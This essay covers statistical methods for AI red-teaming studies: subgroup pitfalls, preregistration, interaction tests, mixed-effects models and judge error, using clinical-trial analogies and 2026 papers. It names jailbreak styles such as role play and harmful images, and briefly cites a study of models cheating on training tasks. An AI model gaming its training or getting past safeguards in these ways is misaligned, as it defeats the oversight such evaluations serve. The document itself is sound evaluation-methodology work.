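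Suppose a trial gives a useless drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000. Each group has 800 robust patients, 5% of whom will die, and 200 frail ones, 40% of whom will die. That makes 120 deaths in each group, or 12%. Now suppose side effects lead half of the frail patients on the drug to stop taking it, while everyone on the placebo continues. A researcher who counts only patients who completed treatment finds 80 deaths among 900 on the drug (8.9%) and 120 among 1,000 on the placebo (12%). The drug seems to cut the death rate by about a quarter because the comparison excludes half of its frail patients, who were the most likely to die.

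A red-team study has an improper subgroup if it sorts requests by how the model responded. One tempting example is to leave out refusals and report how many of the remaining answers were harmful:

| | Requests | Answered | Harmful answers | Harmful, of those answered | Harmful, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30% |
| Attack B | 100 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15% |

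Attack B looks stronger among the answered requests, but it produced half as many harmful answers. The answered requests also differ between attacks, because each attack determined which requests the model answered. Results limited to long conversations have the same problem if refusals tend to end conversations early.

Harm categories are proper subgroups when testers assign them from the request before running the test, but they can become improper when someone assigns them from the full conversation afterwards. If a model refuses to discuss weapons, a human tester may switch to fraud, and a reader of the transcript may file the attempt under fraud. The weapons category would then lose some of its failed attacks, and its attack success rate would look too high. Assigning each attempt to the category it started with avoids this, just as ISIS-2 analysed patients in their original treatment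 group even if they did not receive the treatment.

Medical researchers seem to follow this rule fairly well. It was the only one that most of the claims in Sun and colleagues' review met.

### When authors say that they planned it

Following the other rules has been harder. In one specialized area, *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* found that only three of the 11 trials claiming a subgroup effect gave interaction tests to support it, though most aspects of the methods improved between 2000 and 2019. Readers can at least see whether an article reports an interaction test, but they cannot tell from the article alone whether the researchers planned an analysis in advance.

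*Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Kasenda, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2014) compared trial protocols with the journal articles that followed. This was possible because ethics committees keep the protocols that researchers submit for approval. The team obtained 894 protocols that six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003, and found journal articles for 515 of the trials. Different people extracted the data from each protocol and its article, so that knowing the protocol could not influence how anyone read the article.

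In 81 articles, at least one subgroup analysis was described as specified in advance. For 28 of these (34.6%, 95% Wilson interval 25% to 45%), the protocol did not mention any subgroup analysis, so the problem is common even allowing for the small sample.

Some of the 28 statements may have been true. Researchers sometimes write a separate statistical plan after the protocol but before they see the data, and Kasenda and colleagues did not have access to these plans. The protocol or article mentioned such a plan for 12 of the 28 trials. Even if all 12 plans included the subgroup analyses, 16 of the 81 statements (20%) would have no known document to support them. Nine of the 28 trials had entries in public registries, and none of those entries listed a planned subgroup analysis.

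Protocols that planned subgroup analyses were usually vague about them. Of 252 protocols, 87 planned an interaction test, 17 gave a clear hypothesis and 10 predicted the direction of the subgroup effect. If researchers plan only to look at age, for example, they can choose the age groups, the outcome and the explanation later and still truthfully say that they planned the analysis.

Authors also reported subgroup analyses in 132 articles whose protocols had mentioned none, and left planned analyses out of 64 articles. When both the protocol and the article included subgroup analyses, the number of analyses matched in only 11 of 114 cases. The omitted analyses are the closest medical counterpart to harm categories dropped from a red-team report, though the counts do not show whether the missing results were unfavourable.

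In the protocols that Kasenda and colleagues read, company-sponsored trials planned subgroup analyses more often than others (35.4% compared with 16.6%). Among the trials that published such analyses, 54% of the company-sponsored ones had planned at least one in the protocol, compared with 33% of the rest. Sun and colleagues had found less advance planning in industry trials, but they relied on what the articles stated. The two studies also sampled trials from different years and measured planning differently, so it is unclear whether company trials are better or worse at planning subgroup analyses in advance.

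Kasenda and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a subgroup claim definitively without seeing the protocol and the analysis plan. Their own study illustrates how hard that standard is to meet. They had published a protocol for the larger project, but it mentioned this study without giving details, so they limited the hypotheses they tested.

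## Can the analysis be fixed before the attacks are run?

A red team can preregister its analysis by writing the kind of plan that Kasenda and colleagues looked for in trial protocols and dating it before the first attack. Researchers deposit the plan with an independent registry, such as the one run by the Open Science Framework (OSF), so that anyone can later compare it with the published report. Psychologists and economists took up preregistration after many of their published findings failed to replicate. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026). This suggests less selective reporting, though careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

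AI publication venues do not require preregistration, as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) point out in *Reproducibility*, but some researchers preregister anyway. How much a plan helps depends on how strict it is and whether the researchers follow it. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues set out to measure both in *A preregistration of the project 'The effectiveness of preregistration'*.

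### A specimen plan

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model, B, resists attacks better than its current model, A. A short plan could read:

| Item | What the team commits to |
|---|---|
| Main claim | With equal weights for all ten categories, the attack succeeds on a smaller share of requests for B than for A. The claim holds if the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely below zero. |
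| Models | Exact versions, system prompts and temperature. |
| Categories | Version 2 of the team's list. Each request gets its category before the run and keeps it. |
| Primary categories | Fraud and hacking: lower for B, because its new safety training covers them. Medical advice: higher for B, because the developer relaxed its refusals. |
| Requests | 200 in each primary category and 50 in each of the other seven. Both models get the same 950. |
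| Attack and budget | One named attack, with its code version and settings, and ten responses per request. The unaltered requests also get ten responses each. |
| Success | At least one of the ten responses scores 4 or 5 out of 5 from a named version of the judge. Two people who don't know which model wrote a response check 100 verdicts per model. |
| Exclusions | Empty and blocked responses count as refusals. The team drops a request only if a technical fault stops it from reaching either model. |
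| Stopping rule | The team runs the full list once and does not extend it or cut it short after seeing results. |
| Pilot work | The team tried 12 wordings of the attack on 60 other requests and deposits all the results. |
| Exploratory | Everything else, including the other seven categories taken singly and any category that the team later merges, splits or renames. |

The pilot entry comes from Vaccaro's proposed template for experiments with AI agents. Trying 12 wordings is legitimate, but readers need to know about it because the team may have kept the one that gave the expected result.

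The number of requests should depend on the claim being tested. If the two models get different verdicts on 22% of requests, 200 requests give about an 86% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 30% to 20%, before any correction for testing three categories. Claims that a model almost never fails require more requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a 1% success rate at the usual 5% error level takes 299 independent requests with no successes. By the same formula, 200 requests with no successes rule out only rates above 1.5%.

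One definition of success may not suit every category, so a plan can set a separate rule for each type of harm. Nguyen and colleagues note that help with a harmful task may have to be correct and usable to count, whereas a harassing message is harmful as soon as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of safeguards at Anthropic, counts a response as a success if it earns at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. It classes an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if the attack succeeds on more than five of eight target questions.

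The same study counts red-teaming queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, since the others may not have been attacking the model. The reason is sensible, but a different threshold would change the total, so a plan should set the threshold before the attacks are run.

Cutoffs fixed in advance also stop researchers from reporting a near miss as a success. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a study of models that cheat on their training tasks, logged each prediction and decision rule before the run. The researchers predicted that one correction would suppress cheating, meaning that it would bring the rate below 2%. The rate was 2.19%, and they reported that the correction fell just short.

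Some problems only appear during the run. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives no results for one category of attack because the developers found a limitation in their automated evaluator. They disclosed the omission, but a plan could also include a fallback in case the evaluator fails, such as having people label those responses.

In the benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses in every hazard category except sexual content, where it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. This result would mean more if someone had predicted its direction.

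### Following up surprises

One study can both explore and test to a fixed plan if it uses different requests for each. Red teamers often find things that nobody thought to look for, and a fixed plan alone seems to leave no room for that. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

Before testing, the team randomly divides the requests in each category into a discovery sample and a confirmation sample, keeping requests from the same template together. It runs the discovery sample first and can search the results freely. Before running the confirmation sample, it writes down the one or two claims it wants to test, with a date and a predicted direction. A p-value from the second run has its usual meaning because the team did not use those results to choose the claim.

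The discovery sample must be large enough to find the right category. Suppose the true success rate is 50% for fraud and 20% for each of 15 other categories. With ten discovery requests per category, fraud has the highest observed rate, without a tie, only 54% of the time. With 40 requests per category, this rises to 97%.

A confirmation sample from the same writers can't show that the weakness extends to requests written by other people. New requests from a second team would be a stronger test. They are also the only option when a human tester finds a weakness in free conversation and no list of similar requests exists.

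Vaccaro's template also allows staged plans if the researchers set the rules for moving between stages in advance. For example, a red team could commit to switching to a named backup attack if the first one succeeds on fewer than 5% of pilot requests for both models.

### A registered study of 60,112 responses

For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a plan on OSF and scored 60,112 responses from six models. The study used four existing benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). It used no jailbreaks either, so it is not red teaming, but dividing its results by benchmark raises the same problems as dividing results by harm category.

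The study tested whether scaffolds, the software that developers wrap around a model, change its safety scores. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, which the model answers separately before combining the results.

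A program graded about 81% of the responses by comparing a multiple-choice answer with the key. A language model judged the rest, after software removed signs of which model and scaffold produced them. This blinding prevents the judge from favouring a model or scaffold it recognizes.

Gringras also registered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points, the largest difference the study would treat as too small to matter. A non-significant result doesn't show that two conditions are practically the same, but a 90% confidence interval for the difference does if it lies entirely inside the margin. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

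The table shows the change in the share of safe responses compared with direct answers, in percentage points:

| | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| Social bias | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Truthfulness | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Refusing the right requests | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Overall, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both passed the equivalence test, with intervals of −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28. With a margin of ±1 point, both would have failed. Someone who set the margin after seeing these intervals could therefore have chosen whether the scaffolds passed.

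The overall result also hides large differences between benchmarks. The multi-agent scaffold passed because a gain on truthfulness offset much of a 7.6-point loss on bias. Only four of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks met the margin.

Showing equivalence in a single category takes many requests. If two models get different verdicts on 16% of requests and their observed success rates are identical, it takes about 1,080 requests for the 90% interval to fit within ±2 points. With 200 requests, the interval extends almost 5 points on either side.

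Gringras correctly predicted that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy, but the other three predictions about individual benchmarks did not hold. In the plan, Gringras predicted no change in truthfulness, but map-reduce cut it from 83.5% to 64.2%. Without the dated plan, readers couldn't know that the drop was unexpected.

### Where the study departed from its plan

The most serious flaw was in the sycophancy questions. The 500 that Gringras had registered asked about facts, such as whether the model uses a certain technical mechanism, and did not measure sycophancy. Gringras noticed this after data collection had begun and filed an addendum to the plan, adding 500 questions in which a user expresses an opinion. Gringras kept the original questions and their 12,000 results in the paper as a check on factual recall.

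This repair was reasonable because anyone can read the old questions and see the problem, and their results are still available. But the new questions produced the study's most striking contrast, with map-reduce making sycophancy worse by 16.8 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and better by 18.8 points in Llama 4. They also produced the one successful prediction. Both findings warrant a little more caution than if the questions had been in the original plan. Like the "political activities" category, the mistake shows that a team needs to read its requests before registering them.

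An earlier version of the paper also departed from the plan by searching for key phrases to identify refusals, instead of using a language model as judge. Gringras later returned to the planned method and found that the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one case, the phrase search showed a fall of 14.2 points where the judge showed a rise of 3.6. The plan could not prevent the switch, but readers could notice it by comparing the paper with the plan.

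Exclusions also changed a conclusion. On an early results page, Gringras counted 62,808 responses and wrote that the models' safety rankings "reverse completely" across benchmarks, with a reliability score of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gringras later excluded 2,696 responses, 2,000 of them because a provider had supplied an older Gemini model by mistake. The score rose to 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88, which is too wide to show whether the rankings are reliable.

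A follow-up experiment was supposed to use new questions, as a confirmation sample should, but all 600 turned out to be in the main study too. Gringras presents the results as descriptive only.

### Specification curves

A plan fixes one analysis, but other choices might have been equally reasonable. A specification curve shows how much these choices affect the estimate. Researchers list the reasonable options for each choice, run the analysis with every combination (each called a specification), and plot the estimates from lowest to highest.

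Gringras's main specification curve combines three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, which gives 18 specifications. Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all 18, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 would mean no effect. A wider, exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384 specifications, of which 256 include map-reduce. The odds ratio was below 1 in 249 of those 256.

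The finding for the multi-agent scaffold is much less stable. The main analysis shows a small but significant decline in safety, but 74% of the relevant specifications in the wider curve show a significant improvement. A researcher who reported only one specification could have supported either claim.

Vaccaro gives a more extreme example, from an experiment on whether a number mentioned earlier influences a model's estimates. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of number, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two outlier rules gave 2,430 specifications. The results ranged from estimates moving away from the number to estimates moving toward it more strongly than people's usually do.

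Red teams could produce such a curve from saved responses without running more attacks. Three judges, two cutoffs, three limits on attempts and two sets of category weights would make 36 specifications. The plan should list them all, because a team could otherwise leave out those with inconvenient results. Gringras planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and ran far fewer, but disclosed the change.

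Agreement across a specification curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the specifications reuse the same responses and share any error in them. In a side test of commercial scaffolds, Gringras's scoring program counted the word "I" as a multiple-choice answer. Correcting this error shrank the gap between two products from 48 points to 15. Gringras found the error by reading the responses, since the specification curve had not revealed it.

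### Keeping the plan from developers

A public plan could help a developer train its model to pass the test. Even if the plan left out the requests, the developer could tell from the names of the primary categories where extra training would most improve the results. An outside red team can avoid this by depositing a sealed plan, which has a public date but stays private until the test is over. OSF lets researchers delay publication of a registration in this way.

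A team can also publish a hash of the plan, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. When the team later releases the plan, readers can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. *The Fly That Stopped* (2026), a study of automated security testing, recorded its hypotheses, decision rules and a hash of the analysis code before each campaign that followed the first, exploratory run.

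Sealing plans creates a new opportunity for selective reporting. A team could deposit five plans with different predictions and open only the one whose predictions came true. The registry therefore needs to show how many plans each team has deposited for a study, and the team should have to open all of them.

The team may need to keep the requests secret for longer than the plan, particularly if it wants to reuse them. In that case, an independent reviewer could check before the run that each request fits its category.

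### Rehearsing the experiment first

A registered plan is weaker evidence in a computer experiment than in a clinical trial. A red team could run its attacks in secret, look at the results and then register the plan, all in an afternoon, which would be hard to do with a clinical trial. If it then ran the same requests again, a category that had looked weak only because of the particular requests in it would probably look weak again, and the result would seem to confirm the plan's prediction.

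In 2023, Horton and colleagues concluded that there is little point in preregistering experiments on language models. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, since researchers can try many more versions until one works. Reviews of existing studies are also cheap to redo, yet registering them has become widely accepted.

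Publishing the code lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't reveal the versions the researchers abandoned. In the template, Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose their pilot work and confirm that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can still lie, but they would have to make a specific false statement that others might later expose.

Having a third party run the attacks gives stronger protection. The red team deposits its plan, and an outside organization then writes new requests for the listed categories, runs the attacks once and publishes every result. The red team can't have rehearsed on these requests because they didn't exist when it deposited its plan. This arrangement costs more, and the outside organization needs access to the models and the skill to handle harmful material safely.

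An easier option is to log every call to the models, including pilot runs and failures, with a time and an identifier for each. If a provider hosts the model, the provider's records could show whether the team had sent the same requests before the plan's date. There is no such outside record for a model that the team has downloaded.

Researchers may need identifiers to match each verdict to the request that produced it. Gringras saved the requests sent to a second judge but did not store their identifiers with the verdicts. As a result, 905 of the 3,975 saved verdicts could match more than one request.

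## When is a difference between harm categories real?

A plan that names its harm categories in advance still needs the right test for comparing them. Suppose a red team puts 50 fraud requests and 50 violence requests to two models, with these results:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 points | 0.03 |
| Violence | 15 of 50 (30%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 points | 0.25 |

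The p-values come from the standard z-test for two proportions. Neither p-value tests whether the gap between the models on fraud differs from the gap on violence, so together they don't show that model B is safer than model A on fraud but not on violence. The same problem arises when comparing subgroups in clinical trials.

### Comparing the gaps directly

An interaction test compares the two gaps with each other:

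z = (D₁ − D₂) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

D is the gap between the models in one category, and SE is the standard error of that gap. Here the gap is 20 points for fraud (SE 8.9) and 10 points for violence (SE 8.6). The gaps differ by 10 points, with a standard error of 12.4, so z is 0.81 and p is about 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −14 to 34 points, so the fraud gap could be much larger than the violence gap or somewhat smaller.

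The test also has a version based on odds, which are successes divided by failures. On fraud, model A's odds are 20 ÷ 30 and model B's are 10 ÷ 40, so the odds ratio is 2.67. On violence it is 1.71. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of odds ratios:

2.67 ÷ 1.71 = 1.56

A ratio of 1 would mean no interaction. The 95% interval is 0.43 to 5.6 and p is 0.5, so this version doesn't show a difference between the categories either.

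Comparing p-values instead often gives the wrong answer. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) simulated clinical trials and tested the treatment separately in each subgroup. Even when the subgroups did not truly differ, the effect was significant in only one of them in 7% to 64% of simulations, depending on the design. Interaction tests gave a false positive in 5%, the expected rate.

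If a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap using all its data, it has only about a 50% chance in each of two equal halves. The gap will therefore be significant in exactly one half about half of the time, even though its true size is the same in both. Trial guidelines require interaction tests for this reason.

### Why interaction tests need large samples

Interaction tests rarely produce false positives, but they often miss real differences. Brookes and colleagues found that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect had only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size. Raising that to 80% takes four times as many patients.

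The factor of four comes from splitting the data. With two equal subgroups, each gap is estimated from half of the data, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one gap from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again. If the interaction is r times as large as the overall effect, the study needs 4 ÷ r² times as much data, which is 16 times as much for an interaction half the size and 100 times as much for one a fifth of the size. The team's longer 2001 report gives the same factor of at least 100 for interactions below a fifth of the overall effect, and notes that small interactions are much more likely in practice than large ones.

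This is harder with harm categories because there are usually more than two. If a study divides its requests equally among ten categories, detecting a difference between the gap in one category and the gap in the other nine takes about 11 times as much data as detecting an overall gap of the same size. Comparing the gaps in two of the ten categories takes 20 times as much.

In the example of models A and B, about 80 fraud requests per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point gap on fraud. Having the same chance of detecting a true 10-point difference between the fraud and violence gaps would take about 600 requests in each category. With 50 in each category, the chance of detecting that difference is 13%.

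A non-significant interaction test is weak evidence that two categories are alike. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such results can give "a false sense of consistency", because few trials are large enough to detect interactions. A report should give the interval for the difference, to show which differences the study could not rule out. To claim that an attack works equally well in two categories, a report needs an equivalence margin like the one Gringras registered.

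### Percentage points or odds?

The two versions of the interaction test ask different questions, and they can give opposite answers when the categories have very different success rates. Suppose a new attack raises the success rate on fraud from 40% to 60% and on weapons from 5% to 15%:

| | Old attack | New attack | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40% | 60% | 20 | 2.25 |
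| Weapons | 5% | 15% | 10 | 3.35 |

The new attack helps more on fraud if the improvement is measured in percentage points, and more on weapons if it is measured in odds. Both statements are correct, and a larger sample would only make both more certain.

White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, describe a trial of ultrasound scans for babies with suspected hip problems. Scans cut the share of babies who needed treatment from 97% to 68% when doctors strongly suspected a problem, and from 32% to 28% when their suspicion was moderate. A test of whether the effect differed between the two groups gave p < 0.001 when the effect was measured in percentage points or odds, but p = 0.14 when it was measured as a risk ratio, which divides one rate by the other. If scans had the same risk ratio in both groups, the 32% would have fallen to about 23%, which isn't far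 from the 28% observed. The same odds ratio would have cut it to 3.5%.

White and Elbourne recommend choosing, before seeing the data, the scale on which the effect is most likely to be the same in every subgroup. A significant interaction is then more informative, because it contradicts a reasonable expectation. For red teaming, percentage points show how many more harmful requests succeed, while odds suit categories with success rates close to 0% or 100%, where there is little room for a change in percentage points. Whichever scale the plan names, the report can show the four underlying rates so that readers can calculate the effect on the other scale.

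Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. If a safety fix lowers the success rate on fraud and raises it on weapons, the effects point in opposite directions on any scale.

### Repeated requests and raters

The formulas so far assume that verdicts are independent. In many studies they are not, because the same requests go to several models and several people rate each response.

Suppose nine people each rate a model's responses to 50 requests, giving 450 verdicts. If the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same response is ρ, then m verdicts on one response carry as much information as m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent verdicts. With nine raters and a correlation of 0.7, that is about 1.4 independent verdicts per response, so the 450 verdicts are equivalent to about 68 independent ones.

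A mixed-effects model is a common way to handle this. It estimates several influences on each verdict together:

log-odds of success = model + category + (model × category) + request + rater

The first three terms are "fixed effects", the quantities the study is meant to measure. The model × category term is the interaction, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of odds ratios. The last two terms are "random effects". Each request gets its own adjustment because some are easier to break than others, and each rater gets one because some are stricter. The method assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve and estimates their spread.

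Differences in difficulty between requests matter most when comparing categories. When two models answer the same requests, the difficulty of each request largely cancels out. It does not cancel out when comparing fraud with violence, because each category contains different requests. The precision of a comparison between two categories' success rates depends mainly on how many distinct requests each category contains, and adding models or raters improves it little.

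The simplest mixed-effects models contain only "random intercepts". They let requests differ in difficulty but assume the gap between two AI models is the same for every request in a category. If model A is much weaker than model B on some fraud requests and stronger on others, the intervals will be too narrow. "Random slopes" let the gap vary from request to request, but estimating them takes more data.

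### A study in two languages

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) used this method to test whether a model's weaknesses depend on the language. Twenty-six red teamers wrote 363 harmful scenarios in English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and native speakers translated them into Mexican Spanish. Four models answered every version between October 2025 and January 2026. Nine English-speaking raters scored the English responses for harm from 1 to 5, and nine Spanish-speaking raters scored the Spanish ones, for a total of 52,272 ratings. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

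| Attack success rate (share of ratings) | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. In the mixed-effects model, Pixtral's odds of failure were 3.7 times Qwen's in English but only 0.78 times Qwen's in Spanish, which gives a ratio of odds ratios of 4.8. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single correction to the English scores could predict the Spanish ranking.

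The interaction between model and language looks solid, but the reversal in Spanish is less certain than the paper suggests. The analysis has random intercepts for scenarios and raters but none for individual responses, so it treats the nine ratings of each response as more independent than they are. A rough check is to count each of the 726 responses per model and language only once. Pixtral's 19.3-point lead over Qwen in English and its 3.6-point deficit in Spanish differ by 22.9 points, and the check gives that difference a standard error of about 3.5, so it is far too large to be chance. But the Spanish deficit has a standard error of about 2.5 (p = 0.15), so Pixtral and Qwen may be equally vulnerable in Spanish.

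Using separate raters for each language is another weakness. If the Spanish-speaking raters were more lenient about everything, all four models would look safer in Spanish. Ford and colleagues point out that this could not explain why Qwen moved the other way. But leniency towards particular kinds of response could explain part of it, if one model gives those responses more often. Having bilingual raters score both sets of responses would help separate the two explanations.

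#### What the interactions describe

The paper mainly claims that attacks based on wording, such as role play, are weaker in Spanish than in English, while attacks using harmful images are stronger. It supports this with ratios of odds ratios, each comparing an attack with a reference attack. In English, the odds of success for role play were 3.2 times those for "adding noise", which pads a request with distracting material. In Spanish, they were 1.5 times. Dividing the Spanish figure by the English one gives the reported 0.45. That could mean role play became weaker, adding noise became stronger, or both.

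The finding on images has the same limitation. Relative to text embedded in an image, harmful images were more effective in Spanish than in English by a factor of 1.58. But prompts with images succeeded less often overall in Spanish (22.6%) than in English (26.7%). The interaction shows that the gap between the two attacks differs by language, but identifying which attack changed requires the success rate of each attack in each language.

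#### Harm categories in the same study

The scenarios fell into three harm categories, with 167 on illegal activities, 128 on unethical behaviour and 68 on disinformation. No comparison between categories showed a credible difference, as every 95% interval for an odds ratio included 1. The odds ratio for illegal activities against disinformation was 0.74, with an interval from 0.44 to 1.16.

The interval is wide despite the 52,272 ratings because scenarios within a category differed greatly in difficulty. Their log-odds had a standard deviation of about 1.74. If a typical scenario succeeds 20% of the time, one that is a standard deviation easier succeeds 59% of the time, and one that is a standard deviation harder succeeds 4%. This spread and the number of scenarios in each category are enough to produce an interval of 0.45 to 1.20, almost exactly the published one. Ten times as many raters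 would hardly have narrowed it, but four times as many scenarios would have halved its width on the log scale.

The study therefore doesn't show that the three categories are equally easy to attack. The odds for illegal activities could be anywhere from less than half the odds for disinformation to slightly above them.

Two non-significant comparisons can also differ significantly from each other. The odds for unethical behaviour were 0.93 times those for illegal activities in English and 1.31 times in Spanish. Neither figure is credibly different from 1, but the Spanish figure is 1.4 times the English one. The ratio between them can be estimated more precisely than either figure, because the same scenarios appear in both languages and their difficulty largely cancels out. Only a direct test of that ratio could show whether language affects the two categories differently.

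### Searching many combinations

A team with many attacks and harm categories may search every combination for unusual weaknesses. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) showed that such searches produce false findings if they compare each combination with the wrong baseline. The paper studied bias towards people with particular combinations of identities, but the same statistical problem applies to combinations of attacks and harm categories.

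Audits of this kind often flag a combination if the model treats it more unusually than either identity alone. Rahul and colleagues imagine a model that rates women three points higher than men on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher than Hindus on depression. If the two effects add up, a Muslim woman differs from a Hindu man by three points on anxiety and four on depression, which is a distance of five points by Pythagoras's theorem. That is further than either identity alone would put her, so an audit would flag the combination even though the identities don't interact.

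The same thing can happen in a table of attack success rates. Suppose the overall rate is 20%, fraud requests average 30% across all attacks, and role play averages 30% across all categories. If the two effects add up, role play should succeed on 40% of fraud requests. A rate of 40% stands out from both averages, and a reporter might write that role play is "especially effective on fraud". The interaction is what remains after subtracting both effects:

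Interaction = cell rate − category average − attack average + overall rate

Here it is 40 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 0.

Rahul and colleagues measured how often the usual rule gives false positives. They built artificial datasets from real models' answers, keeping the effect of each identity but removing every interaction. The usual rule, checked by randomly shuffling the identity labels, flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 identity pairs in each dataset, all of them falsely.

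The main cause was the label shuffling, not the number of tests. Shuffling removes each identity's separate effect along with any interaction, so almost any pair with two ordinary effects looks unusual by comparison. When the researchers kept those effects and scrambled only what was left over, the same rule produced 0.03 false flags per dataset, but it found only 32% of the interactions they had planted in other datasets. Measuring each pair's distance from the sum of its two effects found 84%, with 0.09 false flags per dataset.

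They then applied their method to the answers that 13 openly available models gave about 10,000 invented people in India. It flagged 22 of the 738 pairs on average, while the usual rule flagged 52, and only about nine pairs appeared on both lists. Three combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation stood out in nearly every model. When they repeated the test on five models with 5,000 new people, these three mostly reappeared, but only about half of all flagged pairs did. Some real interactions may have gone undetected in the smaller sample, but a result found by searching through many pairs still needs to be tested on new data.

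The search also missed an interaction between caste and social class. Combinations of the two were often too rare to test, and no combination involving caste stood out in more than four models. When the researchers wrote matched descriptions that differed only in those two labels, they found the interaction in 12 of the 13 models. A red team could test a small harm category the same way, by writing each request in matched versions instead of hoping that a broad search contains enough examples.

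#### Interactions created by a cutoff

A success cutoff can also create an interaction. Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 5, allowing fractions, and counts 4 or more as a success. A typical response scores 3.2, and fraud requests and role play each add 0.5. Either alone brings the score to 3.7, a failure, but both together bring it to 4.2, a success. The success rates would show a strong interaction between fraud and role play, even though their effects on the score add up.

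Rahul and colleagues found this problem when they rounded artificial answers to whole numbers. Their method then flagged at least one pair in 20% of datasets with no planted interaction, or in 40% if flags caused by rounding also counted as false. The interactions caused by rounding exist in the rounded data, so a better significance test can't remove them. Teams that save the judge's original scores can check whether an interaction appears only after they apply the cutoff.

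### How judge errors create a difference

Every test above assumes that the verdicts are correct. If the judge makes different errors in different categories, those errors can create a difference between the categories, and larger samples will only make that difference look more certain.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that an imperfect judge will report on average:

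Expected rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true success rate is 20% for both fraud and misinformation, and the judge is good at recognizing fraud but poor at recognizing misinformation:

| | TPR | FPR | Expected rate |
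|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 95% | 2% | 0.95 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 20.6% |
| Misinformation | 30% | 2% | 0.30 × 20% + 0.02 × 80% = 7.6% |

The report would show fraud as almost three times as easy to attack as misinformation. False positives matter more when successes are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that recognizes 95% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will give a measured rate of 5.9%.

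Judge error can distort an interaction test too. If the judge makes the same errors for two models within a category, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. A true 20-point gap would appear as 18.6 points on fraud and 5.6 points on misinformation, so a safety fix that worked equally well on both would seem to work mainly on fraud.

The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more successes for the first and raises more false alarms for the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often marked a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made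 this mistake with other models.

### Judges that ignore a category

A judge may miss a kind of harm that it wasn't designed to detect. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, which Wan and colleagues cite to explain why it disagreed with their hand labels. The tool missed 35 of the 48 successful attacks, and 23 of those were responses to requests for misinformation.

The counts they published for all 1,040 responses make it possible to calculate both error rates. Five of the eight judges show the range:

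| Judge | Successes recognized, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 45 (94%) | 20 (2.0%) |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 (85%) | 27 (2.7%) |
| GPT-4o, asked for a yes-or-no verdict with stated criteria | 39 (81%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 (56%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 13 (27%) | 45 (4.5%) |

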